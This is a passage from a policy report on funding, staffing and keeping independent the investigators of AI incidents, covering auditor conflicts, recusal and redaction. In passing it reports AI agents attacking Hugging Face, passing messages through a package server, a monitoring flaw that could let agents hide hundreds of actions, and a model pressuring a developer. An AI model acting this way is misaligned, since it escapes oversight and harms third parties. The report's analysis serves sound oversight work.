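| Major incidents per year | Two: total $14.4 million | Eight: total $34.8 million |
| Reruns, per incident | $0.1 million: total $19.6 million | $3 million: total $31.2 million |
| Permanent staff | 10: total $19.1 million | 30: total $26.1 million |
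| Contractors' daily rate | $1,500: total $19.8 million | $5,000: total $24.8 million |
| Cost per permanent employee | $300,000: total $20.4 million | $500,000: total $23.6 million |

The total cost depends most on the amount of reading and the number of incidents. Pay matters little, since raising the cost of each permanent employee by more than 40%, to $500,000, adds only $2.4 million. One badly designed search could waste as much, so a government that loses good investigators to save on salaries is probably making a mistake.

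Reruns are the least certain cost. Investigators might be unable to run the model at all, as with HPIM, or might need thousands of runs with groups of agents. Cheap reruns could also mislead investigators. UK AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

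The team would cost about $21 million, roughly twice CAISI's current budget but less than a quarter of UK AISI's. Because the workload is hard to predict, the legislature should fund the permanent team every year and keep the money for computing and contractors in a reserve that the unit can draw on within days. Otherwise, the unit might have to buy computing it doesn't need in a quiet year and ask for more during a crisis.

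### Who should supply the computing

METR took no payment for the July inquiry but accepted free computing credit from OpenAI, as is its usual policy. The investigators cautioned that this reliance on OpenAI could weaken their work (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

When a developer donates the computing for an investigation, it can control the pace. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million at their request. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all twelve times would take about 32 hours at the first limit and just over three at the last. OpenAI was helpful, but a less willing company could badly slow an inquiry without refusing any request.

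The developer may still have to provide the machines, because transcripts containing attack methods and trade secrets should often stay on its premises. The government should pay to use these machines, with the price and minimum speed fixed in advance. Stein and colleagues recommend funding government institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. A levy on all large developers would be better than billing the company under investigation, because a bill would give that company a direct reason to argue for fewer searches.

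Paying for the computing doesn't solve the problem of the developer's own model reading the evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July. An open-weight model is a reasonable compromise between the developer's model and a competitor's, since investigators can run it in the same secure room without sending anything out. If it is less capable, they could still use it to reread a random sample of the evidence and every passage that supports a major finding. People should then read the passages where the two models disagree.

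The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better placed than CAISI to provide its own computing because it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. At the illustrative cost of $2.5 million, reading and reruns for a single inquiry would use a quarter of CAISI's annual allocation.

### Finding people at short notice

| Method | Time to get people working | Main advantage | Main weakness |
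|---|---|---|---|
| Retainer with an auditor or security firm | Days | The team has worked together before | It may be busy, or have ties to the developer |
| Secondment from a university or another agency | Weeks or months | Brings in skills for little money | The home employer can want the person back |
| Special hiring authority | Months | Builds permanent knowledge | Security checks still take time |
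| Reserve roster of individuals | Days or weeks, with checks done in advance | Reaches people who would never join full time | Members may be unavailable or out of practice |
| Team shared with allied governments | Weeks | Small countries gain expertise they could not afford | Secrecy and evidence laws may block sharing |

Retainers work best for the first days after an incident. Stein and colleagues suggest framework agreements, which set contract terms before any work is needed, and a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies. The government should pay something even in quiet years, or the best people will be committed elsewhere when it needs them.

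For secondments, IFP notes that federal agencies can borrow staff from bodies such as universities and state governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from other agencies without charge. It regards these arrangements as stopgaps that could not sustain even a limited version of CAISI, though they may be enough for a single three-month inquiry. NIST also offers arrangements for guest researchers, according to *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

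Recent experience at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests that special hiring authority helps less when staff are needed quickly. The agency lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term, and has since waived its normal hiring limits. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* reports that about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance in September 2026. The Homeland Security Secretary had said in June that hiring the roughly 600 people CISA still needed could take a year. A separate federal programme, the US Tech Force, has hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers, so the government can attract technical people in large numbers, but it takes longer to clear them and get them working on a particular case.

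UK AISI's hiring process, as advertised, poses a similar obstacle. After the written application, candidates face a screening call, a work test and three interviews. They then need security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in Britain. These rules are sensible for a permanent job, but nobody could complete the process after an incident in time to preserve evidence. A government should therefore clear its roster members in advance and give them a short exercise every year.

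Sharing a team makes most sense for countries such as Australia, which may have evidence in their own systems but few people to analyse it. There is some basis for cooperation, as UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. Allies would need to agree beforehand on who may see records that one of them obtained under legal compulsion. Without that agreement, visiting experts might be able to advise on methods but not see the evidence.

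The best combination is probably a small permanent core staff with two or three retainers, plus secondments and a roster to cover gaps. Hiring authority is useful for building the core, but it shouldn't be the plan for an emergency.

### Why people join and leave

UK AISI has shown that a government can recruit strong researchers without matching company salaries. The Star reported that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a government "tour of duty". They get early access to powerful models and some influence over policy. The article still described recruitment as a challenge, and people who regard the job as a tour of duty will eventually leave. An investigation unit should expect turnover and keep good written records of its methods.

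Instability contributes at least as much as pay to CAISI's difficulties. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Researchers considering a large pay cut to join CAISI have reason to wonder who they would be working for in six months.

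Establishing CAISI in law might help, because staff would know that a new administration could not simply close the office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to do this and to authorise CAISI's funding. The bill would not itself provide the money, which needs a separate spending law, and it could not guarantee good leadership.

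The EU's AI Office has had trouble filling senior posts. About a year after its launch, it had recruited 27 technology specialists but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain faces disruption from a reorganisation that is folding its science department into a larger one. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as saying that such a change takes 12 months, equivalent to "three generations of frontier AI models". That may be a slight exaggeration, but investigators who spend a year dealing with a reorganisation will fall behind.

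### The danger of relying on a few auditors

Very few outside investigators are qualified for this work. Between July and November 2026, METR alone carried out or agreed to at least six separate pieces of work on OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments would want to call on the same people. According to Lawfare, the EU's pool of independent evaluators who could assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff.

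This concentration of expertise could stop an inquiry for ordinary reasons. METR's staff might be busy, or might be witnesses because they had already worked on the model. The FTC's interest in METR could take up METR's time even if it has done nothing wrong. Hiring from developers adds people with the right experience but brings conflicts of interest. Investigators trained in the same small group may also share blind spots, and few outsiders could spot a mistake in their methods.

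A government can widen the pool of auditors at modest cost. It could retain at least three teams from different backgrounds, such as an AI evaluation group, a security firm and a university laboratory, and pair them on cases so they learn from each other. It could also give grants for practice investigations. UK AISI already has more than £15 million for outside research, and a small part of such a fund could pay for these exercises. Teams would receive old or artificial transcripts with known gaps and false entries, and the government would see which teams found the flaws. The results would give it some evidence of an auditor's ability before an emergency, so it would not have to rely largely on reputation.

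## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they examine

Training more auditors will not help much if the companies they examine can influence what they conclude. An auditor can be honest and skilled and still write a report that is too kind to the company, because of how the work came about. Six questions show where this can happen:

1. Who selects the auditor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the scope?
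4. Who controls publication?
5. What other business or personal ties does the auditor have with the developer?
6. Will the auditor need the developer's cooperation again?

Most arrangements do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so a simple label of "independent" hides a good deal.

### How bias arises without dishonesty

Suppose ten honest auditors would rate the seriousness of the same incident differently, with an average of 5 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A company that always picked the most lenient auditor would get an average rating of about 3.5. If the company could only guess who was lenient, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, it would still get an average of about 4.2. The company may not intend this result. It may just prefer auditors who seem easy to work with.

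Payment can have a similar effect. Even when an auditor's fee is flat, its next contract might depend on its findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organisations, which are vulnerable to becoming dependent on the companies they assess. They also warn about auditors owning shares in AI companies. Some auditors used to work at these companies, where staff usually have to wait before they can sell their equity. An auditor whose savings depend on a developer's value will probably look harder for innocent explanations of bad evidence, perhaps without noticing.

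A report with a narrow scope can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate, and a short deadline narrows the scope further. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in five business days before the model's release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

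A company's comments on a draft are a less obvious source of bias. OpenAI's comments on the August report about the Hugging Face attack went beyond redactions, and in response Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of those changes may have improved the report, but a company will rarely point out that a sentence is too favourable to it. If a draft contains ten statements that are too harsh and ten that are too lenient, and the company catches eight of the harsh ones, the final version will have two errors against the company and ten in its favour, even though all eight corrections were right. An agency can reduce this problem by also sending the relevant parts of the draft to the victim and to a reviewer with no ties to either side.

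An auditor that sells other services to the company it audits has more to lose than the audit contract. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Koivula and Tlaie use the case as a warning, saying that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Other business can matter even in less extreme cases, because the audit team will know that a severe finding will make work harder for colleagues who sell services to the same client.

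An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for future access. METR has acknowledged that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. SecureBio is more exposed. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluator, where it needs permission to publish. It is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic may well base that decision on the quality of the work alone, but SecureBio's staff know as they write that the company they are reviewing will make it.

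### Four arrangements compared

The table applies the six tests to three arrangements from 2026 and to an expert whom the European Commission could appoint under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

| Test | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July inquiry | Accenture at Anthropic | Goodfire at OpenAI | Expert appointed by the European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI invited them | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Commission |
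| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 of free computing credit | Anthropic pays directly | Payment terms unclear | The Commission |
| Scope | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | Still under discussion in September | Monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | The Commission |
| Publication | Their own report, subject to OpenAI's redactions | At an early stage, with narrower rights than METR has at Anthropic | Goodfire plans to publish some findings as the work proceeds | The Commission decides, within confidentiality law |
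| Other ties | No commercial business; METR has disclosed personal ties to AI company staff | A joint business group, and heavy use of Anthropic's products | OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company | The Act requires independence from AI providers, which the Commission has to check |
| Future cooperation | Needed, and it affected drafting | Needed for both the evaluation and the wider business | Needed to continue the work | Not needed for the case, though the expert may later want work in the industry |

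METR's independence is strong on funding but weak on selection and future access. Its personal ties also matter. NPR reported that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this does not address those ties. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs a person's skills against potential bias.

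Sacks's criticism has some merit, but the direction of any bias depends on which company is under investigation. An investigator with friends at Anthropic could be too gentle with Anthropic and too hard on OpenAI, its main competitor. An agency should therefore check each investigator's ties to the developer being investigated and to its rivals.

Goodfire's work is closer to a technical service than to an audit. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is mildly reassuring, but the possibility of another offer would make it awkward for Goodfire to publish a damaging report about OpenAI. Goodfire may help OpenAI make its models safer, but a government shouldn't count this work as outside scrutiny.

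Having the government appoint the expert does best on these tests because it removes the developer from most of the decisions. But the expert then depends on the government, which may have its own reasons to want a harsh or lenient result. The FTC chairman's stated views on developers' liability, and his seat on a White House task force that appears to favour the industry, show that political pressure can push for either result.

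### Accenture's appointment and the open letter

Anthropic announced on 18 September that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, checking whether they act as intended, and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

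Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR described their business relationship as promoting the use of Anthropic's tools by businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

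On the same day as the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, they said that, at minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

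Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A joint business group that sells Anthropic's products is commercial business, and it would have to be very small to count as insignificant. US accounting rules would probably lead to a similar answer, because they generally forbid direct business partnerships between an accounting firm and its audit client. They do let the firm buy the client's products in the ordinary course of business, so the use of Claude Code alone might be acceptable.

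Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which did not mention the potential conflict. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest to a defence, presenting Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a benefit to the evaluation. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. It said long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent. The partnership isn't exclusive on either side, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

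Accenture has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it could survive losing the evaluation contract far more easily than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could survive losing its only large client. But a severe finding about Claude would also hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic could have partly addressed this conflict by publishing the value of the joint business and barring anyone who works on it from supervising Faculty's evaluators. Without such details, outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work.

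The signatories' conditions, as AFP reported them, would still let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee, and they don't address an evaluator's need for future access. METR meets all three conditions, but its investigators acknowledged that concern about future cooperation had affected their drafting. Anthropic's position on funding is stricter than the letter's.

Anthropic's October terms for METR went further in practice. Six METR employees now have access to internal systems, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings, although it can require narrowly defined redactions that METR may criticise in public. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Negotiation and publicity apparently led Anthropic to concede a great deal. OpenAI's November terms gave its four assessors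 different rights, and Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for deciding in many cases who could join the assessors' teams.

### What a cooperative relationship yields

Investigators often learn things through cooperation that they would miss by demanding documents. An investigator with a subpoena has to know roughly what to ask for, and lawyers will usually have checked the answer. A cooperative engineer can explain that a log is misleading or mention a better one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff answered the investigators' questions while the company's own inquiry was still under way, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back. The UK's AI Security Institute also argues that evaluators improve safety by acting as a "constructive partner" to developers.

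The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system is good evidence for this view. Reuters reported that one of the weaknesses METR and Redwood found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An outside team working from published documents would almost certainly have missed it.

The public may not learn what an auditor learns. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, while only a broad summary was made public. This may be acceptable when the aim is to repair a system, but it is a poor result when the investigation concerns harm to another company, whose staff and customers also need to know what happened.

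California's inquiry is evidence that legal powers don't have to prevent cooperation. If the state's allegation is correct, OpenAI told a prosecutor with subpoena power about more than 80 incidents after publicly reporting only 27. Most engineers would rather explain their work to someone competent than leave that person to guess, and a company has more reason to cooperate if refusing would lead to a court order.

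Anthropic compared METR's position with that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But US bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them when a contract expires. Even so, they can defer too much to the banks, as the finance professor David Beim found when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked him to review its supervision after the 2008 crisis. METR's embedded staff face similar social pressure with much less formal protection.

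A company can cooperate with an auditor without knowing everything the auditor is doing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer. One reason is that a company that can see which records an auditor is searching can prepare its explanation in advance. A good arrangement would let investigators talk freely to engineers while keeping their search terms and early suspicions private.

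The best approach is probably to separate the roles of evaluator and investigator. Embedded evaluators can work cooperatively with a developer in normal times. When a serious incident happens, they should preserve what they know and become witnesses, while a government-appointed team takes over the investigation.

### Auditors who are involved in the incident

Some of the organisations best placed to explain an incident were also involved in it. Irregular supplied the misconfigured test environment behind three of Anthropic's disclosed intrusions, then investigated them, both with Anthropic and on its own. UK AISI ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer, then published a report on it. Anthropic called that report independent, but although UK AISI was independent of Anthropic, it was reporting on a test it had run itself.

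Either body could give an honest and accurate account that still gives the wrong weight to the causes. An engineer who left a network connection open may see it as a small slip and concentrate on why the model kept going once it reached the internet. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access, so its staff might regard that as normal practice and treat the model's conduct as the surprising part. UK AISI later dropped the practice, which suggests that it took its own role seriously.

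Excluding everyone with any connection to the companies would go too far. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Organisations involved in an incident also hold evidence that an inquiry needs.

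A workable recusal rule should therefore apply to questions as well as to organisations:

- An organisation that designed, supplied, ran or approved a system involved in the incident cannot lead the investigation or judge its causes. It must hand over its records, and it can explain them and correct factual errors.
- An organisation that previously tested or advised on a safeguard cannot judge whether that safeguard, or its own earlier work, was adequate. It can work on unrelated questions.
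- An individual cannot take part if they hold a financial interest in the developer or a close competitor, worked for either in the past two years, or have a close personal relationship with someone whose conduct is at issue.
- If these limits leave nobody competent, the agency can grant an exception. It publishes the reason and has a second team repeat the part of the analysis that the conflict affects.

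| Organisation | Involvement | Suitable role | Questions to leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Supplied the environment in three Anthropic cases | Witness and source of configuration records | Why the connection was open, and how much that mattered |
| UK AISI | Designed and ran the Mythos 5 test | Witness and source of all 43 test runs | Whether its precautions were adequate |
| JFrog | Makes the package server that OpenAI's agents exploited | Technical help with reproducing the flaws | Whether the product's design contributed |
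| METR | Reviewed OpenAI's monitoring; has staff inside Anthropic | Transcript analysis in cases its staff did not witness | Whether monitoring it had reviewed should have caught a later incident |

The two-year period is a judgement call, since a shorter one would keep more people available, but many former employees would still have colleagues, shares or loyalties at the company. The rule also leaves UK AISI's case without an obvious investigator. CAISI has the technical skills, but it works closely with UK AISI and might hesitate to criticise it. A panel of academics under a judge or a parliamentary body would be slower but probably more convincing.

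### Registers, accreditation and annual audits

Legislatures have begun to consider rules for auditors themselves. Two California bills from 2025 take different approaches, and neither was in force in November 2026.

AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register in which AI auditors would have to enrol before carrying out certain audits. Members of the public could report misconduct by registered auditors. The register would help an agency find auditors quickly and notice repeated complaints, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

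As introduced, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify developers' models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The Attorney General's approval could keep out incompetent certifiers, but the legal benefit would give developers more reason to seek out the certifier most likely to certify their models. A legislature that wants to use this approach should let the state assign the certifier.

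Accreditation would also have to cover working conditions. AEF-1 already calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Disclosure let readers compare SecureBio's four days with the recommended 20, but it did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Under an accreditation rule, an auditor could lose its status for accepting unreasonable terms, which would give it a good reason to refuse them.

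Illinois has gone furthest among the states in requiring audits. From 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. These developers will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by not inviting auditors, but they will still commission the auditors themselves. A compliance audit also checks whether a company follows its rules, so it won't necessarily explain an incident that the rules did not cover.

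Supporters of the federal FRONTIER Act expect mandatory verification to create a new profession. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill would attract engineers, cybersecurity researchers, auditors and eventually insurers to jobs outside the AI developers. That would ease the shortage of people, but their independence would depend on the number of clients. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. If ten developers have to buy audits and an auditor works for two of them, losing one could cost it half its income.

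### What oversight changed in accounting

The US already has a public overseer for the auditors of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed. The board registers accounting firms, sets standards, inspects a selection of the firms' audits and can punish the firms. The act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the board.

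Inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused for years to let the board inspect accounting firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the US. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals to compare firms that faced possible inspection with firms that did not. Those that faced inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't as strong as an experiment, but it supports the idea that auditors are tougher when someone may check their work.

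The rules also pushed small accounting firms out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 of them stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms. The firms that left tended to be of lower quality, so investors may have lost little. AI has far fewer auditors, so if heavy paperwork drove out even five capable teams, a government might struggle to staff two investigations at once.

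Audits still have serious problems despite the board's work. In 2023, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for 2024 was 39%. Inspectors choose many risky audits, so these are not failure rates for the whole profession. Even so, licensing and inspection don't ensure good work.

Research on consulting fees is more mixed than the Enron story suggests. Koivula and Tlaie say studies of financial auditing show that financial incentives bias findings in favour of management. But an influential study by DeFond and two colleagues, using data from before the ban, found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Auditors' fear for their reputation may have offset the incentive from consulting fees. That protection is weaker in AI, where outsiders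 rarely see enough evidence to tell whether an audit was wrong.

A body overseeing AI auditors could be small and still do more thorough checks, because with perhaps ten large audits a year, it could examine every one instead of a sample. It should recheck some of the underlying evidence, since a well-written report can hide a weak search. For example, it could draw 100 transcripts at random, have a second team read them, and compare the results with the auditor's. Until legislators create such a body, an agency could require the same check in its contracts.

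### Government appointment, pooled levies and cooling-off periods

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private firms that checked their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised trial that assigned some factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate work. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution.

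The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much random selection alone achieved. Measuring smoke is also simpler than explaining an AI agent's behaviour, and rechecks work best when there is a clear right answer. Still, the result strongly suggests a developer shouldn't both choose and pay its investigator.

A levy would be cheap for frontier developers. The illustrative investigation team described earlier would cost about $21 million a year. If Anthropic spreads its planned $1 billion evenly over five years, it will spend $200 million a year on evaluation capacity, more than nine times the cost of that team. Anthropic already supports pooled funding in principle, so a government could ask it and other developers to start paying into a fund before legislation passes.

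A public body, not the industry, should control the fund, set the levy and choose the auditors, with contributions based on revenue or computing use. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because it insured the boilers, the association had a strong reason to find faults: it would have to pay for an explosion. An AI fund controlled by developers would have no such reason. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to AFP, and a public fund could help by paying several teams.

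Cooling-off periods restrict moves between auditors and developers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if a member of an accounting firm's audit team takes a senior finance job at the company they audited, the firm can't audit that company for a year. US law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Staff at the body that oversees auditors need a similar limit. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its senior staff used confidential lists of upcoming inspections, obtained through people the firm had hired from the board that inspects its audits.

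A one-year ban on joining the investigated developer seems reasonable for anyone who led an AI investigation or judged the incident's causes. Junior analysts and contractors who worked on one technical task could have a shorter ban. A longer ban for everyone would deter the people governments most need, many of whom expect to return to industry. The agency could compensate lead investigators who lose a job offer because of the ban, which would cost far less than repeating a distrusted inquiry.

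An agency can adopt most of these protections without a new law. It can sign retainers with several teams now, collect their declarations of interests, and choose at random among those with no conflict when an incident occurs. Its contract can fix the fee in advance, guarantee that an unwelcome finding won't affect future government work, and require the team to report any job offer or new business from the developer within a day. The hardest dependence to remove is an auditor's need for developers to grant it access in future cases. An auditor that relies on developers' invitations for the rest of its work will still worry about losing that access, so the agency should give its retained teams enough regular work that they can turn down a developer's terms.

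## Publishing the findings and acting on them

A report on an incident like July's will contain working attack methods, trade secrets and the names of junior staff, so investigators can't publish all of it. But if they publish too little, the people who need to fix something or decide whether to trust the developer won't have enough information to act.

### Three versions of one report

Xiyue suggests dividing incident information by what each audience needs it for. The public would learn why there is an inquiry, who is running it and when to expect the next update. Officials and independent evaluators would see much more, and only people with an operational need would get the details of an exploit. The proposal covers the first three days after an incident, but the same division would work for a final report.

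| Version | Readers | Contents | Example from July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Events, causes, what staff knew and did, gaps in the evidence, recommendations | Agents used an internal package server as a message board, and some staff had seen this in May |
| Restricted | Officials; affected companies, for the parts that concern them | Longer excerpts, relevant training details, weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet | The more than 100 excerpts of agents' reasoning that OpenAI cut to thirty |
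| Technical annex | People repairing or testing the affected systems | Attack code and exact steps | How the agents got through the package server |

Wijk and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They gave OpenAI a fuller private report and left some search terms out of the public one because the terms named outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. But the fuller report went to the company under investigation, which already had the evidence. A government inquiry should make sure that officials get the fuller report too.

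The public version should include, at least in general terms, any finding that would change a reader's opinion of the company. It should also state the scope of the inquiry and who set it. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI had limited the inquiry into the attack.

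Technical details should stay secret only for a limited time. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually give the supplier a fixed time to repair it before they publish. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, allows 45 days by default, and Google's Project Zero generally allows 90. An investigation could publish its technical annex after 90 days unless someone shows that particular systems are still exposed. Some attack methods will remain dangerous for longer, so officials should decide separately whether to release each passage.

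### Who decides what to remove

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. The Reuters story *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express, reported that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. The September White House accord on independent evaluation left open who would control publication.

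The rule most favourable to a developer lets it remove anything that is not already public and bars the auditor from disclosing the removals. The July review of OpenAI's monitoring came close to this. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers can reasonably believe that the weaknesses in the public summary were real, because OpenAI had no reason to let evaluators invent them. But they can't conclude anything from what the summary leaves out, so if it describes two serious flaws, the full report might contain two or ten.

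A better rule lets the auditor disclose that something important is missing. In the August report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, Wijk and colleagues could say on the first page whether OpenAI's cuts mattered. Readers who trust them can infer that the missing material would not overturn their conclusions.

Whether a clean statement from an auditor means that nothing important was redacted depends on what the auditor counts as important. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR attached a "qualified" statement to some redactions but not to others that removed interesting details supporting its key claims. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. A clean statement from an auditor in that position may mean only that it saw no redaction worth contesting.

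The August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, had some independence even though OpenAI could redact it, since its authors stood by what remained and much of it embarrassed OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that the power to redact meant nobody could call the report independent in any sense. That is too strong, but the commenter has a point about drafts, because an auditor may leave out a passage they expect to be cut, and a redaction statement won't reveal the omission.

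Auditors can also assess the redactions themselves, but an auditor who has seen secret material has not necessarily agreed that it should stay secret. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, it saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out certain nonpublic evidence.

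European competition law provides an example of an outside arbiter. When the European Commission wants to publish a decision about a price-fixing cartel, a company can object that some passages contain business secrets. If the company and the case team can't agree, the decision goes to a hearing officer, who works for the Commission but is not part of the team that investigated the company. The company can challenge the ruling in court. Readers can infer that someone with no interest in protecting the company's reputation reviewed and accepted any remaining redactions.

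The weakness of this system is that objections can delay publication for years. In 2011 the Commission proposed publishing a fuller version of its decision on a hydrogen peroxide cartel. Evonik Degussa, a chemical company that had confessed to taking part, objected. The hearing officer rejected its objections in 2012, and the EU's highest court partly overturned that ruling in 2017. An AI report delayed that long would probably describe models that are no longer in use.

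A government inquiry should use an arbiter but give that person very little time. The retired judge with technical advisers suggested earlier for access disputes could decide these as well:

1. The company marks each passage it wants removed, states the specific harm from publishing it and suggests replacement wording.
2. The investigators accept the change or object within two working days.
3. The arbiter rules within five more. On whether an attack method still works, the arbiter follows the advice of the national cybersecurity agency.
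4. The report comes out on its planned date. Any passage still in dispute is blacked out and labelled "security", "trade secret" or "privacy".

The company should not be able to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has already accepted this condition in its agreement with Apollo.

### Using the findings in court

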